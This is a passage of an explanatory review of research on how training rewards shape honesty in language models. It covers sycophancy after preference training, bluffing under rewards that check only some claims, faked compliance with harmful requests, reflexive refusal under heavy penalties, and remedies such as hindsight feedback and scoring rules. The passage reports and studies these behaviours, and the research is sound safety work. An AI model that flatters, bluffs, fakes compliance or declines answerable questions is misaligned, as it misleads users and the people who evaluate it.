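The belief estimates also have problems. In a third of the scenarios, the correct answer was "unspecified", but the question about belief didn't offer that option. A model that had no belief either way still had to divide its probability between "yes" and "no", so its estimate could reflect how common the feature is or a habit of choosing the first option. RLHF could also have changed the model's answers to this question, because a model trained to answer "yes" to shoppers may answer researchers the same way.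 Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

Their further test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence about either model. They report index values of 0.987 and 0.952, close to complete indifference, but the correlations printed beside them, −0.13 and −0.48, would give 0.87 and 0.52. The printed correlations appear to be ten times too large. The test also used only scenarios where the assistant's information included a drawback that it ought to disclose. If a model recognised the drawback every time, its belief would hardly vary, so the correlation could be close to zero, and the index close to one, however honest the model was.

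*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting when models knowingly state falsehoods, says that it is difficult in general to tell whether a model believes something, but easier when evidence in the conversation establishes what the model believes. The Marketplace assistants are one of the easier cases when the product lacks the feature, because their prompt says so. The rise from 11.8% to 67.9% is therefore good evidence of insincerity even for someone who distrusts the probabilities, as long as the model could still read the list.

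The same reasoning doesn't apply when the feature was unspecified. An assistant that says "yes" in that case has no basis for its claim, but it doesn't contradict anything it was told. This is closer to Frankfurt's bullshit than to lying. The belief estimates are also least reliable in this case.

### Flattery in deployed chatbots

Researchers had been studying a similar problem, *sycophancy*, for some years before these experiments. A sycophantic model affirms what the user seems to believe, even if it is false. In the shop, it would say yes to a customer who asks, "This one's waterproof, right?", even if it isn't. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that chatbots tended to repeat users' stated views back to them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several widely used assistants, and found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Shapira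 and colleagues' analysis starts from this kind of bias.

Lang and colleagues showed theoretically in 2024 that RLHF can teach an assistant to deceive if the people rating it see only part of what it did. Liang and colleagues cite another 2024 paper, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues, as a demonstration that models can earn rewards in ways their developers didn't intend.

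The best-known case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback in training. This fits the shop example, because a user who clicks "thumbs up" usually hasn't yet found out whether the advice was good. But this is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and outside researchers can't confirm how much of the change the feedback caused, because they couldn't repeat the training with a different weight on it.

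### Evidence that other training matters more

If raters' preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for this rise in three small models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The *base* model has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour some answers over others. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also have a final stage in which a program grades their answers.

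Yang and colleagues tested each version in three ways. The first measured how often the model gave up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user objected. The second measured how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured social flattery, such as validating someone's behaviour when most people thought he was in the wrong. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers.

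| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
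| Social flattery | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, decreased it in four others, and left it unchanged in one. Most of the sycophancy preceded preference training. The largest later increase, for OLMo 3 on opinions, came in the stage where a program did the grading.

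They also searched the training data for sycophancy, using a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Preference data and fine-tuning data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. This part of the study is less convincing because the highest-scoring data contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the pattern may partly reflect a friendly tone. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, which suggests the preferences did favour sycophancy even where behaviour didn't change much.

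In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) also found no rise from preference training, in this case in how often models fake compliance with harmful requests. A model fakes compliance when, instead of refusing or complying, it gives an answer that looks dangerous but doesn't work. For two models, they compared versions from before and after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common kind of preference training that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The earlier versions faked slightly more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Deceiving someone who wants to do harm is quite different from pleasing a customer, so this result is little evidence about flattery, but it does count against the idea that preference training makes models more dishonest in general.

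### When the preferred answers come from a more sycophantic model

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object in one of eleven ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. They found a slight decrease for Tülu 3, as Yang and colleagues did.

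Blank and colleagues traced most of OLMo's increase in sycophancy to the models that had written its training answers. In about half of the preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. In the same test, the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo's rate to 35%. When the labels were reversed so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate dropped to 0.6%. Retraining Tülu 3 on answers from the same two models more than doubled its sycophancy.

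The individual examples looked harmless. Only 11 of OLMo's roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in to a false objection in any of them. DPO apparently taught OLMo to be more like the large model and less like the small one in general, and sycophancy was one of the differences between the two.

This shows that preference training can cause sycophancy, but differently than in the shop example. The labels on these Qwen answers depended only on which model had written them, so no rater had to be taken in by a confident tone. OLMo's increase is therefore evidence about the choice of training data and doesn't show that raters reward apparent sincerity.

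### What would reconcile the results

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Shapira and colleagues' analysis predicts that preference training increases sycophancy when the reward favours sycophantic answers and decreases it when the reward favours honest ones. In the Marketplace experiment, the simulated shopper couldn't see the relevant fact and preferred good news, so the analysis predicts a large increase. The preference data for Yang and colleagues' models covered many subjects and came from several sources, so the reward could favour agreement in some places and accuracy in others.

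The models also had different amounts of room to change. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference training, so the training could raise that rate by at most 8.2 points. The Marketplace assistants initially made false or unsupported claims in 12 to 22% of cases.

Differences between the tests may explain why the two studies of OLMo 3 found increases of such different sizes. Yang and colleagues' simulated users made up to four increasingly forceful objections, the last citing a source, and the model gave up its correct answer 60.5% of the time even before preference training. Blank and colleagues used single objections and easier questions. If strong pressure often makes the model give in before preference training, it may hide a change that milder pressure would reveal. Running both tests on the same versions of the model would settle whether the tests explain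 the difference.

Fine-tuning may also pass on the effects of another model's preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that leading models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. A small model that imitates their answers could pick up sycophancy that came from raters. Developers keep the training details and intermediate versions of the leading models private, so researchers can't trace this sycophancy to its source or repeat Yang and colleagues' comparison on the most capable models of 2026.

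A more direct test of the shop example would train two copies of one fine-tuned model on the same questions. The first copy's human raters would see the products' true features alongside the assistant's answers, while the second copy's raters would see only the answers. If raters reward apparent sincerity because they can't see the facts, false claims should increase much more in the second copy. If false claims increase equally in both, hiding the facts from raters isn't the cause, and researchers should examine whether raters prefer good news even when they know it is false, or who wrote the answers the raters compared.

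## When a reward that can check only some claims teaches bluffing

The simulated shoppers in the Marketplace experiment had to judge claims they couldn't check. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with a *checker*, a program that tests a model's claims and rewards the model based on the results. But a checker can often settle only some of the claims. For example, spraying a jacket with water can prove that it leaks, but no number of dry trials can prove that it will keep out every storm. If training rewards both claims, a model may learn to say that jackets leak, because no test can refute it.

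In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive a rule for when a reward that can check only some claims teaches bluffing, and they test it on small language models. A developer can measure most of the rule's terms before training starts.

### Faults that tests miss

Suppose a model reads a short Python function and has to say whether it is correct. One function in the experiments should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a + (n − 1) × d, but the faulty version uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. The model can answer "faulty" and give a counterexample, an input that makes the function fail. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the right result is 9 but the faulty function returns 7, so the checker can confirm the answer by running the function once.

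If the model answers "correct", the checker can only run tests, and a function can pass them all and still fail on some other input. If the model is rewarded for "correct" whenever the tests find no fault, it also gets the reward for faulty programs that pass. In those cases "correct" is a *bluff*, a false claim that is rewarded because the checker can't refute it. The honest answer is riskier because it is rewarded only if the model finds a working counterexample.

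In the experiments, "correct" earned its pay without any tests, so every faulty program stood in for one whose fault the tests had missed.

### Scoring each answer against its group

The models learned through *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in these experiments, and the checker gives each a reward. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

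Let b be the pay for the unchecked claim "correct", r the pay for "faulty" with a counterexample that works, and p the probability that the model's counterexample works. A counterexample that fails earns nothing, so an honest answer about a faulty program earns pr on average. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the group's average reward is expected to be

(kb + (n − k)pr)/n.

Subtracting this from b and from pr gives the expected advantages:

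bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

honest answer: k/n × (pr − b).

The two always have opposite signs, so in any group that contains both kinds of answer, training on average favours honesty when pr/b is greater than 1 and bluffing when it is less than 1. Penalties can't deter bluffing here because nobody detects the lie, so the probability of confirming the truth, multiplied by the reward for it, has to exceed the reward for lying.

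For one model in the experiments, p was 0.66, and in one of the rewards it trained under, r was 1.39 times b. With b = 1, an honest answer receives 0.66 × 1.39 = 0.917 on average, while a bluff receives 1. In a group of four bluffs and four honest answers, the average reward is 0.959, so a bluff is 0.041 above it and an honest answer is, on average, 0.041 below. A confirmed honest answer receives 39% more than a bluff, but about a third of honest answers receive nothing. For honest answers to receive more than bluffs on average, p would have to be above 0.72 or r above 1.52.

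Individual groups vary a lot around these averages. The table shows possible outcomes for this group of eight. The last column applies to the original GRPO, which also divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Counterexamples that work | Chance | Total advantage of the four honest answers | The same, divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.0% | +0.78 | +4.00 |
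| 3 | 39.1% | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 30.2% | −0.61 | −1.19 |
| 1 | 10.4% | −1.31 | −2.43 |
| 0 | 1.3% | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| Average | | −0.17 | +0.17 |

Honest answers come out ahead in 58% of such groups, but their losses in the other groups outweigh these gains, so they do worse on average. Dividing by the standard deviation reverses this. When all four counterexamples work, the rewards differ by only 0.39, and dividing by such a small spread greatly increases the push towards honesty.

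Bottman and Oblomkov left this division out. They calculate that including it would move the threshold for one of their models from pr = b to about r = b, but they didn't train a model with it. Developers who use the original form of GRPO therefore can't assume that honesty needs pr/b above 1.

### What the correct programs add

Training also includes programs that really are correct, where "correct" is the right answer and deserves its reward. But a model doesn't learn a separate habit for each program, so an update that makes it say "correct" about one program makes it more likely to say so about others, including faulty ones. The full rule adds a term for this, κ (kappa). A training step makes the model more honest about faulty programs when

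p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × W_o c/(W_t b).

These quantities depend on h, the probability that the model calls a given program faulty:

- W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the faulty programs, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones. A program adds most when the model is equally likely to give either answer, and nothing when it always gives the same one, because its groups then contain no contrast to learn from.
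- p̃ is the success rate p, averaged over faulty programs with the same weights.
- c is how much less "faulty" earns than "correct" on a correct program. In the code task, this equals b.
- s measures how much an update on a correct program changes the model's answers about faulty ones, compared with an update on another faulty program. It is 0 if the model treats the two kinds separately and 1 if it treats them alike.

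Before training, a code model with 3 billion parameters had a W_o/W_t of 1.04 and an s of 0.89, which put κ at about 0.92. Honesty could therefore rise from the first step only if an honest answer earned about 1.9 times as much as a bluff, by the weighted success rate.

Both sides of the inequality change during training. The model soon becomes nearly certain about the correct programs, so W_o shrinks and κ falls towards zero. A real checker also reinforces only the counterexamples that work, which raises p. The rule therefore predicts three courses:

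- If the pay ratio is above 1 + κ, honesty rises from the start.
- If it is between 1 and 1 + κ, honesty falls and then recovers, provided the model still gives some honest answers when κ has fallen.
- If it is below 1, honesty collapses unless p rises enough while honest answers are still common. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race.

The derivation assumes each training step is small and replaces the varied influence of one program on another with an average. It predicts the direction of a step but not where a whole run will end, so only experiments can show how useful it is.

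### Seven tests of the threshold

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language, because a program can generate as many as needed and check them exactly. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. From the facts p1 and p2 and the rules "p3 if p1 and p2" and "p4 if p3", the goal p4 is derivable. If the last rule required p6 instead of p3, p4 wouldn't be derivable. A proof confirms that a goal is derivable, and a complete list of everything that follows confirms that it isn't. The reward was deliberately set to b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, to make this answer the counterpart of "correct".

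Two of the seven conditions used a general 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles whose proofs were two or three levels deep. Two more used the same models after extra training, which rewarded only answers with valid evidence and raised p. Another two used code models with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters. The last used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could answer school mathematics problems or say "I don't know".

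Bottman and Oblomkov scored honesty as the share of faulty programs that the model called faulty, or the share of underivable goals that it called underivable. They counted a run as surviving if this share ended at 60% or higher and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or lower. The table shows the range of ratios that must contain the threshold, using the p they measured before training.

| Condition | p | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived | Runs at each |
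|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2 and 4 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1 and 1 |
| Puzzles, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1 and 2 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.77 | None collapsed | 1.07 | 3 |
| Code, 3 billion parameters | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| Code, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2 and 1 |

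No run with pr/b above 1 had collapsed by the end, which is a good result for a rule with no constants fitted to the outcomes. But the evidence is limited, even though it covers seven conditions. On code, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.95 to 2. Each code run used a single random seed, and most of the limits in the table also come from a single run each. The models were small, most runs trained for at most 200 steps, and all the results come from one preprint.

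The effect of extra training on the three-level model is stronger evidence than the wide ranges. At r/b = 1.39, none of three runs from the original model survived. The extra training raised p to 0.77, and so pr/b to 1.07, and all three runs from the retrained model survived at the same r/b. This still isn't a clean test of p, because the model had also become more certain about the derivable puzzles, which lowers κ.

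### A control that pays at random

If a better success rate rescues honesty, a reward that doesn't encourage improvement shouldn't. The control experiment gave honest answers a reward of r at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not their evidence was valid. The average reward for an honest answer therefore matched the real checker's at the start, but the model got no extra reward for improving.

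The clearest comparison was on the two-level puzzles at pr/b = 0.95, with four runs under each reward. With the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. With random rewards, all four runs ended at 1% or less. The checked models' success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, so pr/b, recalculated with their current success rate, rose from 0.95 to about 1.06.

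A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only easy puzzles. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the trained models' answers with the original model's success on the same puzzles. The share of valid answers rose 12 points during training. Easier puzzles accounted for about 1 point of that rise, and real improvement accounted for about 11.

In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five of the checked runs, collapsed in two and ended in between in two. It collapsed in all nine random-reward runs. Honesty survived in both random-reward runs above the threshold, so random rewards weren't harmful in themselves. These results are strong evidence that checking did more than set the average reward, at least on the puzzles. There was no random-reward control for code or for "I don't know".

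Just below the threshold, chance decided which runs recovered. At 0.93, two checked runs looked alike for the first 30 steps, but one ended 76% honest and the other 35%. A simulation of the race, fitted to runs at other ratios, could therefore estimate only the odds of recovery. Before the three-level model's runs at 0.92 finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a forecast that each checked run would have a 4 to 13% chance of surviving, every random-reward run would collapse, and the checked runs would stay more honest.

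All of this happened, but the first part was an easy test, since the forecast implied a 66 to 88% chance that none of three checked runs would survive. The difference between the rewards is more informative. The checked runs ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the random-pay runs ended at 0.2% or less. The simulation got the order right, but in most runs honesty had fallen further by step 40 than it predicted.

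### The early dip, and paying too much for honesty

At ratios between 1 and 1 + κ, a run can look like a failure before it succeeds. On the two-level puzzles at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dropped from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to at least 94%. The drop was much larger on code. At 1.25, the smaller code model flagged none of the faulty programs at step 30 but 39% of them by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward taught only bluffing.

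When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, κ became zero and the dip disappeared, as the rule predicts. The model caught 92% of faulty programs by step 10, compared with 26% when training included correct programs. But by step 30 it called every program faulty, including the correct ones. The correct programs had caused the early dip, but they had also kept the model from learning to call everything faulty.

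Rewarding "faulty" too heavily can have a similar effect even when correct programs are included. Each update that favours "faulty" on a faulty program also makes the model more likely to call correct programs faulty, and above some reward ratio this outweighs the reward for calling them correct. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated this threshold from measurements before training, at a pr/b of about 2.2 for both code models. The table gives results on equal numbers of faulty and correct programs, so the overall accuracy is the average of the other two figures.

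| pr/b | Smaller model: faulty programs caught | Correct programs recognised | Overall | Larger model: faulty programs caught | Correct programs recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 3% | 100% | 52% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% | 49% | 94% | 72% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 77% | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 69% | 87% | 52% | 70% |

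Honesty scores are highest at a ratio of 3, but only because the score ignores correct programs. Of the programs that the smaller model labels "faulty", 77% are faulty before training and 63% after training at a ratio of 3. The word has become a less honest signal, even though the model now catches nearly every fault. Too little reward for honesty leads to pooling on "correct", and too much moves the model towards pooling on "faulty".

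On code, honesty fell at first when the ratio was below about 2.1, and the model started to reject correct programs when it was above about 2.2. Honesty rose from the start without this side effect only in the narrow range between the two. The range was wider on the puzzles because a valid proof of a derivable goal earned more than a bluff, which gave the model more reason to answer correctly on those goals.

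Other training has had similar side effects. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work in which rewarding a model for resisting sycophancy raised the share of true statements it called false from 38.5% to 51.5%. In another study they cite, models trained to debug with only unit tests as the reward learned to report bugs in correct code.

### Starting generous and then cutting the pay

A model that starts below the threshold has to improve before bluffs replace its honest answers. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest a schedule that gives it more time:

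1. Train it with the checker at a ratio where pr/b is above 1, so that its success rate rises and it becomes certain about the items on which the unchecked claim is true.
2. When its new success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at lower pay, cut the pay.

On the two-level puzzles, they trained a model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, which raised its success rate to 0.87. They then cut the reward to the level at which the original model had a ratio of 0.95. The trained model stayed at least 89% honest for another 100 steps. Bluffs returned and reached about 8% of its answers, then fell to about 2%.

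When rewards in the generous phase were random, the model was just as honest before the reward was cut, but its success rate hadn't improved. After the cut, with the real checker in use, its honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%. So a developer can't tell from honesty alone whether a model is ready for a lower reward, and needs to measure its success rate too.

The three-level model benefited more from its generous phase, the extra training that rewarded only valid evidence. Afterwards, at r/b = 1.39, three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. Three runs that trained at this ratio from the start ended between 20% and 47%. But the first group trained for 200 more steps in total, and honesty in the second group was still rising when training stopped. Training the second group for longer would show how much of the advantage comes from the order of training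 and how much from its length.

Nobody tested the schedule on code, where both steps are harder. A generous ratio has to stay below the ceiling of about 2.2, or the model will start to call correct programs faulty. Developers also can't reward only claims backed by valid evidence, because a claim that a program is correct has none, and the model would then have no reason to call any program correct.

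### Whether the collapsed models still knew

A model that calls every goal derivable may have lost the ability to tell which goals are derivable, or it may still represent the difference but no longer report it. The Bullshit Index can't distinguish these cases because it is undefined for such a model. Bottman and Oblomkov instead used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted the probe to the two-level model before reinforcement learning, when the probe identified derivable goals with 99% accuracy, and then left it unchanged.

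They applied the probe to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. For a random pair of puzzles, one derivable and one underivable, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92 to 99% of the time. New probes fitted to the collapsed models classified at least 97.5% of puzzles correctly. The models therefore still represented the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, although they gave nearly every puzzle the same answer. The result was similar but weaker on the three-level puzzles, and they did not run this test on code.

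It is less clear that these models believed one thing and said another. The probe's scores for underivable puzzles had risen so far that, at its original cut-off, it classed 55 to 98% of them as derivable, matching the models' claims. If the original probe measured belief, many of these false claims were sincere.

The starting model almost always answered correctly, so the probe may have learned to detect the model's inclination to say "derivable" rather than whether the puzzle was actually derivable. If training raised that inclination equally for every puzzle, all the scores would rise and their order would stay the same, as happened here. The probe results show that the model still has usable information about the truth, so training could probably restore honest answers without teaching the task again. To show that the model was insincere, researchers would need a measure of belief that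 doesn't depend on what the model is about to say.

### When the safe answer is "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models guess by comparing them to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know a date does best to write one down anyway. Nine of the ten widely used language model tests examined in the paper grade this way, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below an answer that contains errors.

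*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later *Nature* version, compares two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. One model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will tend to choose the one that guesses.

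The usual remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, a model with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p)L on average by answering. This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. This threshold is a case of *Chow's rule* (1970). *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states that the best policy is to decline when the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for declining.

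Adding L to all three rewards doesn't change how they compare, and it turns this into the bluffing rule. "I don't know" then always earns L, so b = L, and a right answer earns 1 + L, so r = 1 + L. But the roles are reversed, because the safe claim is now an admission of ignorance. With no penalty, b is zero and guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. If the penalty is large, a model can learn to say it doesn't know even when it does.

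Bottman and Oblomkov's model with 1.5 billion parameters answered about 70% of school mathematics problems correctly, so the threshold penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. At a quarter of this penalty, the model declined 1 to 3% of problems. At four times the penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the penalty, it still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy in training soon rose above the 75% required at that penalty.

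Chow's rule applies to each question separately, so an ideal model would decline the problems it was likely to get wrong and answer the rest. The trained model mostly answered everything or nothing. At the low penalties, it answered most of the problems it should have declined. A penalty can therefore make declining selectively the best policy without training the model to do it.

More moderate rewards have worked better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderately rewarding "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

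Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. Having each model answer twice, and decline if the two answers disagreed, improved its score at every penalty. Under ordinary grading, the same precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high leaderboard rank would have had a reason to leave it out.

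## Which kinds of feedback make honest reports pay

Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket is waterproof. He controls his words and tone, but not whether the jacket keeps her dry. If his bonus depends on how she feels as she leaves the shop, he can earn it whether or not the claim is true. If it depends on how she feels after wearing the jacket in a storm, a false claim will usually lose him the bonus.

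The same test applies to the feedback that trains a model. Feedback can reliably reward honest reports only if the reward depends on the state through evidence that the sender can't choose. Penalties for liars need such evidence, and so does Bottman and Oblomkov's schedule of rewarding honest answers generously and then reducing the reward. Feedback designs differ mainly in where they get this evidence.

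### Rating advice after the consequences

In the Marketplace experiment, simulated shoppers rated the assistant before they knew what they had bought. Liang and colleagues propose moving the rating to after the purchase, which they call *hindsight simulation*:

1. The shopper talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A simulator shows her what happens next, for example that the television she bought doesn't have the 8K screen she needed.
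3. She then compares this experience with another one, and her preference trains the assistant.

The simulator can be a language model, even a copy of the assistant, and it doesn't have to be right every time, but it mustn't see the conversation. As long as it doesn't, its mistakes make the feedback noisier without letting the assistant improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more favourably. In the earlier shop chatbot example, hindsight raises the chance that the rater discovers a false "yes" to nearly 1, so deducting slightly more than half a point is enough for honesty to score higher than lying.

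Liang and colleagues tested the method on 200 people, who shopped in 10 of the simulated scenarios. Half the people used a copy of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used a copy trained on hindsight ratings. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

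| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the shopper did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. The developer would also have learned little about the first assistant from them, because its ratings had no significant correlation with how well its shoppers did. The second assistant's ratings did correlate with how well its shoppers did.

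The study shows that people are better off with the resulting assistant, but a language model gave all the training feedback, so it doesn't show that people's own hindsight would train the assistant equally well. Hindsight can also miss false claims that keep someone from buying. People who bought nothing in this study learned nothing more about the products. If training feedback worked the same way, an assistant could wrongly tell a shopper that no television had an 8K screen, and she would go home without ever finding out. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the simulated shopper complete information, which could expose this mistake, but real shoppers rarely get that. Some consequences also take years to appear or have many causes, and a simple simulation may not capture them.

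### Paying for the right degree of confidence

An assistant who says "It's waterproof" may be 60% sure or 99% sure. To learn which, the shop can ask him for a probability and charge him according to the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability he states, q, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the jacket is waterproof and 0 if it isn't. If his actual probability is p, he expects to pay

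p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

He can't change the last term. The term before it is zero only if q = p, so he pays least by stating exactly what he believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The table shows what he pays if he believes there is a 70% chance that the jacket is waterproof. The last column shows the average charge if the shop doesn't square the difference.

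| Stated probability | Charge if waterproof | Charge if not | Average charge | Average without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without squaring, he does best to claim certainty, so the exact form of the charge matters as well as its link to the outcome.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train language models. The model answers a question and states its confidence in the answer. It gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If it states its true confidence, it scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, where p is the chance that its answer is right. Its average score is therefore highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right. It could avoid the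 Brier penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, but it would then score 0, whereas an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average.

Not every proper scoring rule has this advantage. The logarithmic rule subtracts a penalty of −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer and honestly reporting 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, for a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues show that the method can work with any proper rule that limits the size of the penalty.

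*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward by averaging a penalty for wrong answers over every level of risk that a user might tolerate. If all levels are equally likely, the reward is 2qv − q², where q is the model's stated confidence and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This equals v − (q − v)², the reward that Damani and colleagues use. The model can then state its confidence once, and each user can decide whether it is high enough.

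Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that it could answer by combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other sets of questions.

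| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second model had a calibration error of 0.37, exactly the error of a model that always claims to be certain and is right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it was in effect pooling on "I'm certain", giving the same report whether it was right or wrong.

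A low calibration error doesn't by itself make confidence useful. A model that said "62%" after every answer and was right 62% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to trust. Its average Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The third model scored 0.21, so its confidence carried a little information about individual answers.

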